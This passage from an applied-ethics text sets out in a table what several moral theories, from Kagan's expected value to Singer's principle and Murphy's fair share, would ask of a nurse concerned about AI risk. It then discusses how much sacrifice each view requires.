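| Kagan's expected value | Write, unless the letter is as likely to do harm or the evening could do more good elsewhere |
| Budolfson's criticism | First find out whether the politician's decision is still open |
| Nefsky's account | Write while public pressure might still matter |
| Singer's principle | Keep giving time and money to whatever does the most good, until it costs something comparably important |
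| Murphy's fair share | Do what would be enough if everyone did it, then stop |
| Kant's duty to help | Make a real effort for other people, on AI or something else |
| Lewis, Soares and Salamon | Keep up ordinary life, and don't act out of dread or guilt |

Only Singer's principle could require a sacrifice as large as changing careers, and even then the nurse might do more good by staying in nursing and donating. If the nurse already spends both evenings at a food bank, Kant would not object, but Singer would ask whether that is the best use of the time.

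A nurse who spends an evening looking for something useful to do about AI and finds nothing is not at fault for leaving the problem to others. Someone who accepts the 5% estimate and says they care, but has never looked, is harder to excuse.
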